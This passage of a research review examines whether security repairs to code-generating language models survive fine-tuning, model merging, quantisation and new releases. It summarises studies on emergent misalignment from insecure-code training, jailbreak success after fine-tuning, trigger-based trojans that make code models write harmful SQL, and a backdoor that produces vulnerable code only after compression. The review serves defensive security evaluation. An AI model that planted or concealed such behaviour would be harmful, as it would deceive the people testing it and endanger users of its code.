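The closest experiment appears in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. The researchers repaired models with UltraEdit, which changes a small set of weights near the end of the network in under two minutes. They used 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from SVEN's data, covering nine weaknesses. For each pair, UltraEdit makes the model more likely to continue the code with the secure version.

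The edits made some models worse at programming. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from solving 43.6% of the HumanEval exercises to 32.4%. To restore this ability, the researchers trained the edited models on ordinary programming requests and answers. They expected this training to overwrite some of the edits, so they added a penalty for moving the edited weights:

loss = −Σ log P(token | request, earlier tokens) + μ × Σ (current weight − weight just after the edit)²

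The second sum covers only the weights that UltraEdit changed, and a larger μ holds them more firmly in place. The researchers call the whole procedure SafeEdit and normally set μ to 0.001. They then retested the models on the nine weaknesses. The table shows the share of programs, generated at a temperature of 0.4, in which CodeQL found no weakness.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After further training |
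|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.8% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 62.2% | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71.3% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| CodeGen-6B | 65.4% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 75.0% | 77.9% | 77.5% |

The researchers conclude that SafeEdit largely preserves security, which holds on average but not for every model. Llama 3.1-8B lost 8.6 of the 9.5 points it had gained from the edit, and DeepSeek-Coder lost 3.5 of 5.4. Three other models became more secure. At a temperature of 0.1, DeepSeek-Coder's final score was 72.2%, below its 77.8% before the edit. These figures come from only 24 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.1-8B's final score runs from about 45% to 86%, so the result for any single model is uncertain.

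Cutting the penalty weight μ to a tenth of its usual value lowered two models' security scores by 3.1 to 5.3 points compared with the full penalty. Llama 3.1-8B then scored slightly below the original, unedited model at both temperatures tested. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stayed above its original score.

A developer can apply this penalty only if they know which weights the edit changed. A customer who downloads a repaired model and fine-tunes it in the usual way would not have this protection, so a direct test would need to include that case.

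Some of the final scores may also reflect the ordinary training more than the surviving edit. On 17 weaknesses that the edits had not targeted, Llama 3.2-3B averaged 49.3% originally, 48.8% after the edit and 54.8% after the ordinary training, so that training probably made the model's code safer in general. This improvement could have hidden some loss of the repairs to the nine targeted weaknesses. Giving the unedited models the same training would separate the two effects.

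Refusal training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, offers an analogy. Attackers write prompts called jailbreaks to get around it. *NeST* (2026) tested jailbreaks on 10 models fine-tuned for specialised uses. They succeeded 53.8% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for the models before this fine-tuning. Applying NeST, a method that trains selected neurons, then lowered the rate to 0.8%. Fine-tuning for another purpose can therefore weaken a safeguard, and developers can sometimes restore it afterwards, but the size of the loss may be different for secure coding.

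### Training on text that contains no code

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether training on something unrelated to programming makes a model's code less secure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2,000 public internet comments, either toxic or harmless, with about 145,000 tokens in each set. The models then solved the HumanEval exercises five times, and Bandit and Pylint scanned the programs.

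The researchers report relative increases in vulnerabilities of 16% after training on harmless comments and 34% after training on toxic ones. The next table gives the absolute rates for some of the versions, with Bandit's and Pylint's rates added together, as the researchers do. A pass is one run through the training data.

| Model and training | Combined rate | Bandit's part | Exercises solved |
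|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 14.4% | 1.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama, harmless comments, 1 pass | 14.9% | 1.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama, toxic comments, 1 pass | 18.4% | 1.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama, harmless comments, 8 passes | 15.5% | 2.7% | 46.1% |
| Llama, toxic comments, 8 passes | 20.3% | 2.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen, original | 10.0% | 3.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, harmless comments, 1 pass | 11.2% | 5.1% | 15.9% |
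| Qwen, toxic comments, 1 pass | 12.4% | 4.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, harmless comments, 8 passes | 10.0% | 3.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen, toxic comments, 8 passes | 12.4% | 3.8% | 18.5% |

In all six comparisons with matching settings, the model trained on toxic comments had the higher combined rate. But most of the flags came from Pylint, which mainly checks for programming errors and poor style. Bandit, the security tool, flagged Llama's programs about equally often after toxic and harmless training. The toxic comments may therefore have made Llama's code sloppier without making it easier to attack.

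The 16% average for harmless comments depends heavily on one version of Qwen, which was trained at a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step). Its combined rate rose from 10.0% to 17.8%. The rate rose by no more than two percentage points in any of the other five versions trained on harmless comments.

Qwen's results don't clearly support Wu and colleagues' further conclusion that longer training makes the damage worse. With the other settings unchanged, Qwen's rates after 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes through the toxic comments were 12.4%, 13.4%, 12.7% and 12.4%. Llama solved 5 to 7 points fewer exercises after one pass, although the researchers say programming ability held up.

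The original Qwen model solved only 16% of the exercises, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 82% in the model-editing study. An error in prompting the larger model or collecting its programs may explain the low score, and could also have affected the number of flags.

Neither model had been security-tuned, and HumanEval is a poor test of security, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much of a repair would be lost. It does give a reason to rerun security tests after any fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to code.

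Insecure code in a prompt had less effect in another experiment by the same team. They showed six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 C and C++ functions and asked for a new function in the same style. After seeing a vulnerable function, the models reproduced its weakness in 48.7% of cases on average, compared with 45.4% after seeing the fixed version. All six models reproduced the weakness more often after seeing the vulnerable version, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of them.

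### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow coding task can therefore change how a model behaves on other tasks.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other kinds of training data and with reinforcement learning. They compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found patterns they call misaligned personas. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a persona as a type of person whose behaviour the model has picked up from its training text. The most influential pattern was associated with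 toxic behaviour and could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned.

The OpenAI team also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. Many companies would use more data than that to adapt a model to their work, so a security repair might also be easy to undo. But the experiment reversed harmful training, and a repair may be more or less durable.

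Restoring a model's general behaviour doesn't necessarily make its code secure again. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a model with LoRA while removing the internal pattern linked to the misaligned persona. The rate of wider misbehaviour fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random pattern of the same strength lowered the rate only to 4.4%. After retraining a model that has learned to write insecure code, a developer would therefore have to test its code as well as its answers to general questions.

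The same paper reports that a model can become misaligned again after its alignment has been restored. In a model with 32 billion weights, LoRA training on insecure code brought out the misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Results from a durability test that uses only LoRA may therefore be wrong for a developer who updates all the weights.

Later training can also weaken insecure behavior that someone planted on purpose, as prompt tuning and prefix tuning did in Lee and colleagues' test with poisoned data.

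### Merging models

Developers can combine separately trained models by adding and subtracting their weights, without training again. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, used this to make code more secure. They trained two copies of the same model on SVEN's pairs, one to prefer the secure programs and the other to prefer the insecure ones. They then combined the changes:

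new weights = original + (secure copy − original) − 1.5 × (insecure copy − original)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.52 in the secure copy and 0.47 in the insecure copy. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 1.5 × (−0.03) = 0.565. The formula moves the weight towards the secure copy and away from the insecure one.

On 17 tasks covering the weaknesses in the training data, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 60.0% to 96.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but only from 66.1% to 68.2% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. CodeQL checked the programs for security, and functional tests checked whether the same programs worked. Subtracting too much of the insecure copy's change made the code less likely to work.

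The training method affected how well the changes could be combined. For both Qwen models, ordinary fine-tuning moved about 96% of the changed weights in the same direction in the secure and insecure copies, probably because both copies were mainly learning to write the kind of code in the dataset. With LPO, which concentrates on the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs, only 17% to 21% moved in the same direction. Combining LPO's changes gave the best results overall.

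The experiment shows that weight arithmetic can transfer a security improvement to a model. It doesn't test whether an existing repair survives a merge with a model trained for another purpose, such as answering medical questions. In such a merge, the other model's changes might affect the weights the repair depends on.

### Compressing models

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, which could affect a repair that made only small changes to the weights.

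The available studies measure related risks in models that had not been repaired. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested shell commands that install software packages. Compression to 8 bits had little effect on how often the suggested packages had known vulnerabilities, and may have helped slightly in larger models. At 4 bits, the vulnerable share rose sharply, especially in the larger models, and the models suggested more packages that did not exist. Choosing a package is a different task from writing safe code, but the findings suggest that a test at 8 bits may not predict results at 4 bits.

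Compression can reduce harmful behaviour. *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025) examined two models poisoned to write harmful SQL in response to a trigger. Quantization made little difference to Llama 2, but it made the attack work less often on Code Llama, particularly at 4 bits. It may have disrupted the planted behaviour, and it could in principle disrupt a useful repair in the same way.

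An attacker could also deliberately hide insecure behavior that appears only after compression. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated a model that scored well for security at full precision but usually wrote vulnerable code once compressed. Testing the full model is therefore not enough if people will use a compressed version.

### New releases

A developer moving to a new release often has to start from different weights. DeepSeek's flagship grew from 671 billion weights to 1.6 trillion between V3.2 and V4 Pro, so a LoRA correction made for the older model would not fit the newer one. The developer can reuse the tests and perhaps the training examples, but has to repeat the training.

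The new model may also need a different repair. The CWEval results showed that a release can lose one of its predecessor's weaknesses but bring back another that the predecessor had avoided. Most of the old training examples might then address a weakness the new model no longer has, with none covering the one that returned. Data built from a model's own mistakes, as in ProSec, is especially likely to go out of date.

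Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that companies compare each new version with the previous one for every type of weakness, and that developers rerun security checks whenever the model changes. This can mean frequent testing. MiniMax, for example, released three flagship models in less than six months, between December 2025 and June 2026.

Changes to the software around a model can also matter. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study by Elgedawy and colleagues that collected 450 programs from nine AI platforms in three rounds between November 2023 and March 2025. By the last round, every platform could produce working code for all nine tasks after requests for revisions, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently. Each platform combined a model with other software, so we can't tell from the study which part caused a change. Developers who rely on such a platform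 would need to retest each class of weakness when the platform changes, even if the model's name stays the same.
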